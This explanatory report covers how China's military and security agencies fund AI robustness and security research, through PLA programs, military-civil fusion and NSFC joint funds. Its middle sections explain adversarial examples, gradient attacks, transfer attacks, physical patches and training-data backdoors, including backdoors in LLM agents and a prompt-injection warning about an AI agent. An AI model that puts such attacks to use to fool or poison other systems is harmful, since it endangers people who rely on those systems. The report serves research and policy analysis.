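# How China's military and security agencies fund research on AI robustness and security

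## What are China's defense research channels, and what is AI robustness?

China's armed forces and security agencies fund research on how to fool artificial intelligence (AI) systems, how to protect them from attack, and how to build unmanned vehicles that act alone and still obey their commanders. Military scientists do some of this work. Researchers at civilian universities also do some, and publish much of it in ordinary computer science journals and conferences. The budgets are largely secret, so outsiders rely mainly on policy documents, published papers, and the grants listed in those papers.

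### The institutions

The Chinese Communist Party commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), through the Central Military Commission (CMC), chaired by China's leader, Xi Jinping. Two bodies inside the CMC fund research. The Science and Technology Commission looks for technologies that could matter in a future war, and the Equipment Development Department manages the development and purchase of weapons.

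The PLA also employs its own scientists. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), in Changsha, is its main science and engineering university. The Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), in Beijing, is its highest research academy and works on doctrine as well as technology.

A civilian agency, the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), supervises the state-owned companies that build China's weapons. It also helps run several universities that train engineers for those companies.

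The security ministries are separate from all of these. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, and the Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and counterintelligence. Both have reasons to care about attacks on AI. In March 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned users of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, that attackers could hide instructions in web pages to trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published its own guidance, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. The manual is evidence that the ministry follows the risks of AI agents, but not that it funds research on them.

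Defense money reaches AI security research by four routes:

- The PLA pays scientists at its own institutes, NUDT and AMS among them, out of the military budget.
- Defense bodies such as the CMC's Science and Technology Commission award program grants for particular projects, and civilian researchers can win some of them.
- Defense key laboratories, which form China's highest-level network for military research and often sit inside a university or a state company, support work on military problems.
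- The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the main funder of basic science, runs joint funds with partners who contribute money, and the partner may be a defense body.

### Military-civil fusion and its new name

Military money can reach civilians through three of the four routes, under a policy called military-civil fusion. Cleveland (2019), in *Opening Statement of Vice Chairman Robin Cleveland*, described it as a "whole-of-nation effort" to link commercial production, research institutions and military programs. Cleveland was speaking at a hearing of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, includes universities among the partners, along with civilian industry. The policy is meant to move military inventions to civilian companies ("spin-off") and civilian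 inventions to the military ("spin-on"). Spin-on matters more for AI because companies and civilian universities lead the field in China, as they do elsewhere.

The idea is old, but Xi made it a national strategy in 2015 and, in January 2017, set up and took charge of a central commission to carry it out, according to War on the Rocks. At first the government promoted the policy loudly. *National Strategic Integration* (Cheung, 2023) describes a stream of policy documents, trade fairs and open scholarship. The publicity alarmed foreign governments, which saw the policy as a scheme to turn civilian know-how into weapons. In 2019 the Chinese authorities censored the term, and it largely disappeared from public view.

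Official texts now use the phrase "integrated national strategic system and capabilities" (一体化国家战略体系和能力), which Cheung shortens to national strategic integration. Xi had used the phrase since 2017, but it drew little notice. Cheung found that it appeared in four major Chinese news outlets and on the defense ministry's website an average of fewer than 20 times a year from 2017 to 2021. It appeared 127 times in the first nine months of 2023, mostly after Xi explained the idea to military delegates at that year's National People's Congress, the national legislature.

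Whether national strategic integration is military-civil fusion under another name is partly a matter of judgment. Cheung calls it a successor that is "bigger, bolder, and broader", since it also covers areas such as strategic reserves, infrastructure and preparation for war. Researchers at AMS define the "capabilities" in the phrase as the ability to organize and use a country's strategic resources, power and means for national goals, which is far wider than sharing technology. But according to He Kun, a specialist at the PLA's National Defense University, the old commission directs the new effort and still has "military-civil fusion" in its name. Cheung calls He's account a rare description of how the system works. He adds that a second Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, founded in 2023, most likely shares the lead, though no published document settles the point.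 IGCC (2025), the University of California institute that Cheung directs, still presented national strategic integration as the governing approach at the end of 2025.

The newest official statement is the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026 (USCC, *China Bulletin*, 2026). The title of its Chapter 56 uses the new phrase, but K. Tristan Tang, who studies the Chinese military, still reads the chapter as being about military-civil fusion. Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* points to two additions that no earlier plan under Xi contained: a procedure for the military to submit its requirements to civilian planners, and "green channels" to speed advanced civilian technology into military use.

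American officials still use the old name, military-civil fusion. In a December 2025 report quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), the Pentagon wrote that the PLA uses military-civil fusion to make sure that academic and commercial AI researchers give "robust, continuous support" to military projects. Tang's evidence suggests a less efficient system. The PLA's own newspaper complained in 2019 that civilian participation was slow or even stalling in some regions, and in 2025 officials were still reworking the rules by which companies qualify. Tang argues that a plan's need for special channels hints that the normal ones remain blocked. But much of this evidence concerns companies that want to supply the armed forces. Professors apply for research grants through a different process, so trouble in procurement is weak evidence about research funding.

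### Adversarial examples

Much of the research in question starts from one weakness of modern AI. An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x, which to a computer is a long list of pixel values, and returns a label. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that the label comes out wrong. Liu (2021), a set of lecture slides by Xianglong Liu of Beihang University in Beijing, contains the usual definition. In slightly different notation, the attacker looks for a change r such that

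f(x + r) ≠ f(x), with ‖r‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖r‖ is the size of the change, often measured as the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is a limit small enough that people don't notice the change. In Liu's illustration, a person sees a panda in both images, but the neural network classifies the original as "panda" and the altered copy as "gibbon".

A linear classifier, the simplest kind, shows how an invisible change can do this. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "tank" if the total is above zero and "truck" if it is below. Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average size is 0.5. An attacker who knows the weights lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 on average, so together they lower it by 1,000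 × 0.005 = 5. An image that scored +2 now scores −3. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the standard logistic function, its confidence in "tank" drops from 88% to 5%.

Random changes of the same size have very little effect. If every weight has a size of 0.5 and a coin toss decides whether each of the 1,000 inputs goes up or down by 0.01, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.01 × 0.5 × √1,000, or 0.16. The worst combination of changes moves the score about 32 times as far, and the gap widens as the number of inputs grows. A classifier can therefore pass every test with noisy images and still fail against someone who is trying to break it.

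Deep neural networks are not linear, but over small distances they often behave as if they were. Liu's slides trace this "linear hypothesis" to a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who built a fast attack on it:

r = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Here L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is, θ stands for the model's weights, and y is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the loss. The attacker changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases it, as in the example with the 1,000 inputs. The attack raised a linear classifier's error rate on images of handwritten digits from 1.6% to 99%. A stronger version, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and brings the image back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside.

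Both attacks need the model's weights, which an army will seldom have for an enemy's model. An attacker can instead alter an image to fool a substitute model and hope that it also fools the real target. Such attacks often failed when Yinpeng Dong began studying them for a doctoral thesis at Tsinghua University. The thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning* (Dong 2021), greatly raised their success rate with two techniques. The first carries momentum from each step of the attack into the next. The second computes the change to the image over a set of slightly shifted copies, so that the change depends less on the details of the substitute.

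### Patches and backdoors

An attacker in the field cannot adjust each pixel that reaches a camera. A physical adversarial patch solves this problem by dropping the rule that every change must be small. The attacker may change the image as much as they like, but only inside one region, which they print and stick on an object. The patch has to work from many angles and against many backgrounds, so the attacker searches for the pattern p that maximizes an average:

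E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))].

A(p, x, l, t) is image x with patch p pasted at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or change of scale. E is the average over many images, locations and transformations, and ŷ is the wrong label the attacker wants. In the best-known demonstration, which Google researchers published in 2017, a patch placed beside a banana made a classifier label the image "toaster".

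Liu treats the physical attacks as the more serious threat, although they are harder to carry out because light and weather vary, cameras add noise, and the attacker usually knows nothing about the model. In one test, the researchers stuck printed patches on real traffic signs and photographed the result. The classifier's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 17.2%. Other researchers in Liu's survey made a patch that hides whoever carries it from a person detector. Results like these hold for the models and viewing conditions tested, and a different sensor may need a different patch.

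A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants in a model. For example, an attacker who can add pictures to the training data of a road-sign classifier might paste a small yellow square, called the trigger, onto a few hundred photographs of stop signs and label them "speed limit". The trained model still classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, so the usual tests don't reveal the problem, but it classifies any stop sign with a yellow sticker as "speed limit". Someone who can edit the model's weights directly can get the same effect without changing the training data.

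Backdoors also work on newer systems, such as agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI, describes an experiment in which researchers at Peking University and WeChat AI planted backdoors in such agents. They had substantial success with agents that shop online or operate software tools.

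### Adversarial training

The main defense against adversarial examples is to train the model on them. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss on the training data as small as possible. Adversarial training looks for the weights that make the average loss small after an attacker has done their worst to every example:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + r, y) ].

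Mathematicians call this a min-max problem, because the inner part, the attack, maximizes the model's error and the outer part, the training, minimizes that maximum. The developer takes a batch of images, attacks the current model with projected gradient descent, adjusts the weights so that the model does better on the attacked images, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each round takes several times as much computation as a round of ordinary training because the attack has several steps.

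In the linear classifier, the worst attack always lowers the score by 5 points, so an image that scores +7 stays positive at +2, but one that scores +4 falls to −1. Halving all the weights would not help, because the scores of clean images would halve too. Dropping inputs that contribute little does help. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 inputs together add only half a point to the clean score of +4. Without them the image scores +3.5. If the weights of the remaining 400 inputs still average 0.5, the worst attack lowers the score by 2 points instead of 5, so the image ends at +1.5 and keeps its correct label. However, losing that half point will make the classifier mislabel some clean images, and adversarially trained models do often lose some accuracy on ordinary inputs.

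The protection also depends on which attacks the developer used in training. Dong found that existing methods produced adversarial examples with too little variety, which limited the robustness of models trained on them. Dong proposed training against a distribution of altered images around each original, and also built a benchmark that compares models by robustness curves, because a single score at one attack strength can mislead. These methods do little against backdoors. A trigger such as a yellow square changes a few pixels by far more than ε, and the defender has to look for the backdoor in the training data or the weights.

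### Security, robustness and alignment

English-speaking researchers sort AI failures into fields with different names, which are easiest to tell apart by who or what caused the failure. Suppose a reconnaissance drone flies over a tank and does not report it.

If the tank's crew had covered it with a printed pattern that fools the drone's classifier, the failure is one of AI security, the protection of AI systems from people who tamper with their inputs, data or weights. If fog or fresh snow caused the failure, with no attack involved, the drone lacked robustness, the ability to keep giving right answers when conditions change. If the air was clear and the tank bare, the developers may have penalized false alarms so heavily in training that the drone learned to ignore any vehicle it couldn't identify with certainty. The drone then did what its training rewarded rather than what its developers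 wanted, which is a failure of alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

AI robustness and AI security overlap because adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand deliberately altered inputs, belongs to both. Concordia AI accounts for this overlap in *The State of AI Safety in China*. It defines security as preventing attacks on AI systems and leaves out most of that subject, but it counts the resistance of the most advanced models to adversarial attack as a safety topic. It also leaves out lethal autonomous weapons and papers about smaller models. Its count of Chinese safety research would therefore exclude a defense-funded paper on adversarial patches for a small road-sign classifier.

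The sorting is harder in Chinese because one word, *anquan* (安全), means both safety and security. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that in English, security usually implies an adversary, while safety covers harm in general. Translators from Chinese have to choose between the two words, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, has used both. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper*, a translation of a Chinese document from 2019, mostly uses "security". CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), a translation of a draft national standard for generative AI, mostly uses "safety", although the Chinese drafters used "security" in their own English title.

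The draft standard shows how much the word *anquan* can cover. It is mainly meant to stop chatbots from producing content that the Communist Party objects to, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, but the drafters also told companies to watch for backdoor and adversarial attacks. So when a Chinese grant or laboratory has "AI *anquan*" in its name, the money may go to censorship, defense against attackers or accident prevention. An English translation hides this ambiguity because the translator has to pick one word. Technical terms are more exact. The Chinese title of Dong's thesis uses *lubangxing* (鲁棒性), which is borrowed from the English "robust", and the word for alignment is *duiqi* (对齐). To learn what a grant paid for, a reader has to look for these narrower terms in the papers or read the experiments.

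## Why does the Chinese military want AI that withstands attack?

The PLA wants AI to find targets, sort through sensor data and help its officers decide faster than their opponents. It calls this goal "intelligentization" (智能化) and treats it as the third stage of its modernization, after mechanization and the spread of information networks. Relying on AI also gives an enemy something new to attack. Chinese military authors have discussed that danger for years, mostly in journals for Chinese specialists. Their articles are the main public evidence of why the PLA would pay for research on robustness and security.

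### What Chinese authors worry about

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) reviews 130 Chinese-language articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focuses on the 59 that discuss obstacles to building or using it. People in the PLA and its academies wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defense industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Most of the other 11 list no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defense industry or other government bodies.

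Most of these authors think AI could help China catch up with or overtake the American military, but many also distrust the technology as it stands. Some call its vulnerability to specialized attacks on software or hardware an Achilles' heel, and some mention adversarial examples by name. Others fear that an enemy could contaminate training data, tamper with algorithms, or hide in a Chinese network. They also think camouflage and false targets could fool Chinese sensors.

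However, the authors complain more often about explainability, which is whether a person can tell how a system reached its answer, than about vulnerability to attack. Of the 20 examples Bresnick gives of their doubts about trustworthiness, eight concern explainability and only two concern robustness or security. The examples are a selection rather than a count of articles, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

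Poor data makes the Chinese military's AI more vulnerable to attack. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so its engineers have little combat data, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it. Even a war might not help much, because confusion and enemy deception would make it hard to label the new data correctly. A neural network trained on too little data performs badly in unfamiliar situations, and some authors blame the same shortage for its vulnerability to adversarial examples.

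The authors also think the PLA's testing is weak. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, trials are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and the PLA lacks common standards for trials. The authors propose standard datasets for judging AI-enabled missiles, better simulations, and special test sites for unmanned equipment. But none of the testing proposals that Bresnick describes includes a deliberate attack on the model.

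If the PLA fields AI systems that it cannot trust, they could fire on friendly troops or civilians, or raise a false alarm that starts or widens a war. They might also be less useful, because soldiers will not rely on a machine they distrust, so even a commander with no interest in AI safety has a reason to want robust systems.

Fear of escalation is probably more common in Bresnick's sample than in Chinese military writing as a whole. To find articles, Bresnick searched a Chinese database for terms such as "artificial intelligence" paired with "weapon", "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability". Articles that use the last three terms are usually about how wars start.

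### What changed between 2016 and 2025

*Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, an earlier CSET study of 58 articles from 2016 to 2020, found that their authors already feared that relying on AI would leave weapons open to adversarial examples, and that cyberattacks could threaten command systems. They also thought AI would raise the risk of miscalculation between China and the United States. They tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because of outdated or inaccurate projections, and cited the supposed gap as a reason for China to speed up its own research.

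The most recent of the three reviews is *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. It covers more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. It draws on 16 journals with PLA connections, though the connection is sometimes loose. Some are leading Chinese journals on AI or automation in which PLA researchers often publish.

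Most of this newer material is about speeding up the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. A smaller part deals with a growing list of weaknesses. Writers worry about backdoors in AI systems, about enemies who send fake signals, maps and videos, and about attacks on the computing centers and power plants that AI depends on. Some worry about hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that large language models produce, which were hardly a military concern in 2016. Others fear "information cocoons", in which officers see only the options that their software offers.

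Some PLA researchers had also gone beyond identifying weaknesses and begun working on them. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 article in which scholars at the PLA's Army Research Institute set out a way to assess how vulnerable AI systems are, though the article's title mentions only the evaluation of defenses against backdoors.

Escalation was prominent in the two CSET studies, but Wang and colleagues found little about it, or about AI that slips out of human control. One exception was a warning from researchers at NUDT that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country", presumably the United States, to intervene abroad. The RAND study could not establish why others wrote so little on these subjects. PLA researchers may not be interested, may discuss them only in classified journals, or may leave them to civilians. Method could also account for much of the difference, since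 CSET's researchers were looking for arguments about strategic stability, while RAND's started from technical journals and the military press.

Despite these differences, all three reviews contain complaints that the PLA lacks good data and that enemies could attack its AI, so neither complaint is likely to result from one set of search terms.

### From journal articles to official policy

None of these articles is official policy. In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (2021), Bassler and Noon noted that the PLA had not yet adopted a definition of intelligentization or a formal plan for it, and called the theorists' writings "not authoritative". In 2024, Bresnick still found no official guidance on how the PLA intends to fight with AI.

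Even authors inside the PLA may not know about its newest systems, and those who do would rarely be free to publish. Open criticism can also damage a career. Bresnick therefore counted a recommendation to develop a technology as evidence that the PLA is short of it. That is a sensible way to read cautious authors, but it may overstate the problem, since engineers also recommend improvements to things that already work.

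*PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, is closer to the leadership than any technical journal, but it is probably less candid. Wang and colleagues warn that news articles put more weight on political correctness and may leave out embarrassing weaknesses.

The journals are still worth reading because, as CSET argued in the earlier study, high-level plans are a poor guide to what engineers build. Journal articles show which problems officers and engineers consider worth writing about, but not how many senior commanders agree or whether anyone has paid for a solution. The RAND review did not record who funded the research it covered, and lists this as a future improvement.

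### What the PLA asks companies to build

Purchasing documents are a better sign of what the PLA will spend money on. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In a request for proposals, a buyer describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. Many of these requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so the PLA was probably buying prototypes.

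If the worries in the journals had turned into purchases, some requests should ask for models that resist adversarial examples, for ways to deceive an enemy's AI, or for tests of how models behave under attack. Probasco and colleagues describe dozens of requests, and none clearly fits. Some come close:

| Need | Nearest requests | How they fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Recognition of camouflaged people; identification of a face turned 60 degrees, with up to 97% accuracy | They deal with disguise and awkward angles, not with patterns computed to fool a neural network |
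| AI security | Face recognition with "anti-spoofing features"; AI tools that detect cyber backdoors | Anti-spoofing does protect an AI system, but only from fake faces; the second request appears under network security, not the security of AI models |
| Deception of enemy AI | Algorithms that interfere with communications; decoys for network intruders; deepfake generators | The targets are radios, hackers and human audiences |
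| Testing | Three benchmark datasets for deepfake detection; stress tests of encryption | The benchmarks test AI models, but only at one task; the stress tests use AI to examine encryption |

The deepfake request is the closest to robustness research, because a deepfake is an input made to deceive. The request was for four detection models and the three benchmark datasets. Other requests were for algorithms that keep communications working when an enemy jams them, an older military problem that does not depend on the flaws of neural networks.

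This gap between words and purchases is weaker evidence than it looks. Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests by type, and they checked only a large subset by hand. They left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, where robustness matters a great deal, for later papers. Classified purchases are missing. A buyer might also include a robustness requirement in the technical details of a contract for something else. Above all, a military that wants new science on adversarial examples would normally give a laboratory a grant, not ask a company for a finished product within six months. The requests suggest that AI security was not prominent in the PLA's open purchasing, but they reveal little about what it pays researchers to study.

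### Why the same research serves attack and defense

The journal articles mostly present robustness as protection. But to train a model to withstand attacks, a laboratory must first produce those attacks, and an army can also use them against someone else's AI.

Suppose each of the 1,000 weights in the earlier tank-or-truck classifier has a size of 0.5. To harden the classifier, a laboratory works out the worst change of 0.01 per input, which cuts the score by 5. An enemy has its own classifier, which the laboratory has never seen, but both were trained on pictures of tanks, so 80% of their weights have the same sign. On the enemy's classifier, the laboratory's change lowers the score by 0.005 through each of 800 inputs and raises it by 0.005 through each of the other 200, for a net fall of 3. A tank that scored +2 now scores −1, and the enemy's classifier calls it a truck. If only 65% of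 the signs matched, the score would fall by 1.5 and the classifier would still call it a tank.

How much the research helps an attacker therefore depends on how closely the substitute model resembles the target. Techniques such as Dong's, which make attacks less dependent on the details of the substitute, make success more likely. A switch from cameras to radar could make it much less likely. Some defensive work also gives little help to an attacker. Careful records of where training data came from, for instance, protect a model without showing anyone how to fool another one.

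The PLA openly discusses attacking an enemy's AI. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), *PLA Daily* set out a plan for "counter-AI warfare" with three targets. Forces would attack an enemy's data by planting false examples and changing how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors. They would also attack its algorithms with inputs designed to exploit weak points, and its computing power by striking data centers or flooding the battlefield with electronic noise. A 2024 study by PLA researchers lists adversarial attacks and backdoors among the available methods.

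The RAND review appears to draw on the same *PLA Daily* article, a May 2025 account of "anti-artificial intelligence operations" by two professors at the PLA's Army Engineering University. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that the PLA fears attacks on its own computing centers and power plants, while Defense One presents it as a plan for attacking other countries. Both readings can be right, because a list of ways to break an AI system is also useful for defending one.

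Some of this now appears in training. In one exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, the defending side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The attackers' AI-assisted targeting system mistook the decoys for real targets. The attackers gave away their positions by firing at them, and the counterattack "destroyed" more than half of their artillery units. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment began requiring its pilots to tell real targets from fake ones. But decoys are far older than machine learning, and neither exercise shows that the PLA has used an adversarial patch or any other product of robustness research.

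Defense One makes a similar argument about Chinese companies. RealAI's RealSafe automatically builds test cases designed to fool a model, and the article argues that such tools, though sold for defense, also improve the skills needed to attack an opponent's algorithms. The argument is plausible, but the article gives no example of the PLA using a tool this way.

American officials reason along the same lines, so Chinese authors have good reason to expect attacks on their AI. In Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nick Wager of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency described the weaknesses of autonomous systems as "as much opportunity as that is vulnerability". Wang and colleagues suggest that China's competitors could deceive parts of the PLA's kill chains, and Probasco and colleagues urge the US government to invest in deception.

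Some Chinese defense researchers treat attack and defense as a single subject. *Offensive and defensive operations and future trends of intelligent warfare* (Tong and Huang, 2024) argues for building one system that covers both intelligent attack and intelligent defense. The funder of a grant for "defense against adversarial examples" may therefore want to protect Chinese target recognizers, fool foreign ones, or both, and readers can't tell which from the grant's title.

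## Which defense programs pay for this research, and how does the money reach a laboratory?

Defense bodies award some research grants themselves and route others through the NSFC. Outsiders know more about the NSFC route, because the NSFC publishes guides with topics, grant sizes and conditions. Four programs have left usable figures in open documents:

| Program | Who pays | Money per project | Scale |
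|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment pre-research, 2018 list | The CMC's Equipment Development Department | Usually at most 500,000 yuan; caps of 2 to 3.5 million yuan for key topics | More than 200 topics |
| NSAF, 2020 | China's nuclear weapons laboratory and the NSFC | 500,000 yuan for a small project, 3 million yuan for a key one | 847 projects since 2001 |
| Enterprise joint fund, 2019 (CETC's part) | The defense electronics group CETC and the NSFC | About 2.6 million yuan | 42 topics |
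| Ye Qisun fund, 2026 | An unnamed partner and the NSFC | About 2.6 million yuan | 118 topics |

At 6.9 yuan to the dollar, 500,000 yuan is about $72,000 and 2.6 million yuan is about $377,000. The rows are only roughly comparable because the 2018 figures are ceilings, while the others are averages that exclude university overhead. Their sum is not a total for AI security, since most of the money goes to subjects such as explosives, radar and jet engines.

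### The military's own programs

The CMC's Science and Technology Commission runs two programs whose names appear in computer science papers. The Basic Strengthening Program (基础加强计划), nicknamed the "173" program, funds the basic research behind future weapons. The defense science and technology innovation special zone (国防科技创新特区) funds riskier ideas, with faster procedures than ordinary weapons research.

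The Equipment Development Department's pre-research program (装备预研) is closer to actual weapons. It pays for technology that an equipment project may need some years later, and part of the program is open to universities. SASTIND runs the National Defense Basic Scientific Research Program (国防基础科研计划), which mainly serves the companies that build weapons.

Much less is public about the commission's and SASTIND's grants than about the NSFC's. Papers that acknowledge the 173 program show that it provided funding, but they seldom state the amount or describe the original call. The purge of senior officers that reached the CMC in 2025 may have disrupted grant-making. The open calls do not show whether the commission's leadership or structure changed in 2025 or 2026.

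### A 2018 call for research on combat behavior

The pre-research program is the easiest of the military's own programs to follow, because a long list of its topics came out in August 2018 and at least one civilian university posted it for its staff. Topic 61400010106, for example, is "methods for modeling intelligent combat behavior," in a group on simulation and evaluation.

According to the entry, the military wants intelligent equipment that can cope with complicated battlefields. The winning teams were to model how a machine perceives and decides, using a framework based on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. They were also to find ways of representing what sensors pick up on a battlefield, and to train deep neural networks to produce plans of action. Finally, they had to show in a trial that the system could evaluate such plans. The stated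 goal was equipment that keeps learning and adapts its decisions on the spot.

The funder planned to support three projects costing at most 500,000 yuan each, for a total of no more than 1.5 million yuan (about $217,000). Paying three teams to work on the same question presumably lets the funder compare their approaches, or at least protects it if one of them fails.

The public record ends with the list, which does not name the applicants, reviewers or winners, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the funder made all three awards. They can trace the funding further only if a winner publishes a paper that acknowledges the grant.

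A grant of 500,000 yuan is small for this list, which also includes up to 3.5 million yuan for a study of how slender bodies disturb one another when launched together from one underwater tube. Most of the AI topics are in the cheaper class. At that price the military was buying early research from a university group, and probably not a system it could field.

Several of the other AI topics come with numerical targets, which show what the funder meant by a reliable system:

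- A system that recognizes threatening behavior must handle at least five kinds, such as aiming a tank gun or throwing a grenade, with 80% accuracy and within one second. It must also judge the behavior of soldiers, civilians and rioters, and it is meant to support autonomous decisions.
- A system that detects targets on a complex battlefield must be right more than 70% of the time.
- A system that combines several kinds of camera must detect targets 30% better on average at night, in fog and in rain.
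- A planning system must infer the state of a battle from incomplete information with more than 80% accuracy.

All of these are averages over test cases, so a team could meet every one without testing its model against an adversarial example.

One topic that comes closer is a method for working out the structure of an enemy's combat network, and how its commanders direct it, from battlefield data that may be false or incomplete. The target is 90% accuracy at a given level of noise, not accuracy against changes chosen by an opponent, although false data could certainly come from an enemy.

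The list also includes a topic on security flaws in the software of networked military devices, for which the winners had to detect 15 types. This is ordinary cybersecurity work, which would protect an AI system only as it would any other program. None of the topics covers attacks on AI models or defenses against them. The list covers one part of one program in one year, so the department may have paid for such work under another heading, in another year or in secret.

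### How a joint fund works

The partner in a joint fund contributes money and gets some influence over the research topics in return. The NSFC takes the applications and manages the grants much as it does its ordinary ones, so the application looks familiar to a professor even when the partner builds weapons.

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) sets up joint funds with government departments, provinces and companies, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Joint Funds* (2026), a notice for the university's researchers. Most of these partners are not military. The round that the university announced in May 2026 included the battery maker CATL and the food company COFCO. A reader therefore has to know which joint fund a grant came from to tell whether it involves military money.

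### NSAF, the nuclear weapons laboratory's fund

The clearest and oldest example of a military partner is the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), the only organization in China that develops and produces nuclear weapons. It lies in a remote area and has long struggled to attract scientists. In 2000 it began a trial with the NSFC to interest outside researchers in its research problems, and a year later the two made the arrangement permanent under the name NSAF.

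*Twenty Years of the NSAF Joint Fund* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021), a history by staff of both organizations, reports that the fund had spent 729 million yuan by 2020, with 405 million from CAEP and 324 million from the NSFC. China's civilian science budget therefore paid for 44% of the research that the weapons laboratory had requested. Annual funding grew from 10 million yuan in 2001 to 75 million in 2020.

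The fund's name is another example of how hard *anquan* is to translate. Its managers call it the "National Safety Academic Fund" in English. The translator who translated the history for CSET chose "National Security Academic Fund" because the Chinese phrase plainly means national security, and suspected that the managers wanted a name that sounded harmless abroad.

CAEP controls the topics. Until 2018, its institutes proposed topics and a panel of CAEP experts chose among them. A second panel, organized by the joint fund's office, then checked that the chosen topics were original and counted as basic research. Since 2019, CAEP has asked senior scientists who work on national security tasks to define the main problems directly, and has kept the broad directions fixed for five years at a time.

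Once the NSFC has approved a project, three parties sign an agreement: the CAEP unit that proposed the topic, the institution that will do the work, and the fund's office. The agreement sets out the plan and the form the results will take. CAEP also assigns one or two of its young researchers to projects, which gives them training, and pays extra for their work. More than 1,000 have taken part since 2000, and some now hold senior posts at CAEP. At the end of a small project, the unit that proposed the topic meets the researchers to discuss how far they have solved its problem.

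Wang and colleagues count 137 institutions that won NSAF projects. Of these, 115 are civilian, with no tie to the military industry, and they received 85% of the projects. Universities, with or without such ties, received 81%. A university's civilian status therefore does not reliably show whether it works on problems set by the weapons laboratory.

The history also credits the fund with 15,295 papers, whose authors came from nearly 1,300 institutions in 64 countries and regions. That is about 18 papers per project, including the many small ones. Scientists often list several grants on one paper, so the fund probably paid for only part of the work behind many of these. The papers are not necessarily all weapons research, and some foreign co-authors may not have known who the partner was.

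NSAF seems to matter little for AI security. Its main fields are electronics, mechanics, physics, materials and optics, and the examples in the history concern uranium corrosion, explosives and instruments. NSFC's project guide, *2024年度NSAF联合基金项目指南* (2024), offers about 2.6 million yuan per project over four years, for topics that include software for Chinese supercomputers and the behavior of projectiles that enter water at high speed. NSAF is useful here as a model because its managers have described in unusual detail how a weapons laboratory can direct civilian research through the NSFC.

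### The Ye Qisun fund and its unnamed partner

The Ye Qisun fund's partner is hard to identify. The fund is named after the physicist who founded Tsinghua University's physics department. NSFC's *关于发布2026年度国家自然科学基金“叶企孙”科学基金项目指南的通告* (2026), the guide for the 2026 round, describes the fund's purpose as basic and exploratory research that meets the needs of "industrial science and technology", and it does not mention the military.

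Applicants could choose topics such as controlling a thin-walled hypersonic vehicle, judging the damage done by a high-speed projectile, or hiding a ship's funnel from both radar and infrared sensors. One topic concerns buoys that detect and jam an aircraft's radio signals. Another is about aiming a high-energy laser from an aircraft, and its stated goal is to bring such lasers into combat use. Other topics, including fusion reactors, drilling on Mars and inspecting optical chips, have obvious civilian uses.

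The NSFC requires applicants to apply together with an organization that belongs to the partner. Before applying, they must ask the fund's office about the need behind a topic, and the office also tells them which organizations qualify. They must promise to help the partner use the results, with technical advice and services, even after the project ends. The NSFC normally funds one project per topic. Funding all 118 topics would cost about 307 million yuan over four years, but the guide does not commit the NSFC to funding them all.

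The NSFC also relaxed its limit on how many projects a scientist can apply for and hold at one time, to attract applicants. An application to the Ye Qisun fund does not count toward that limit until the NSFC has formally accepted it.

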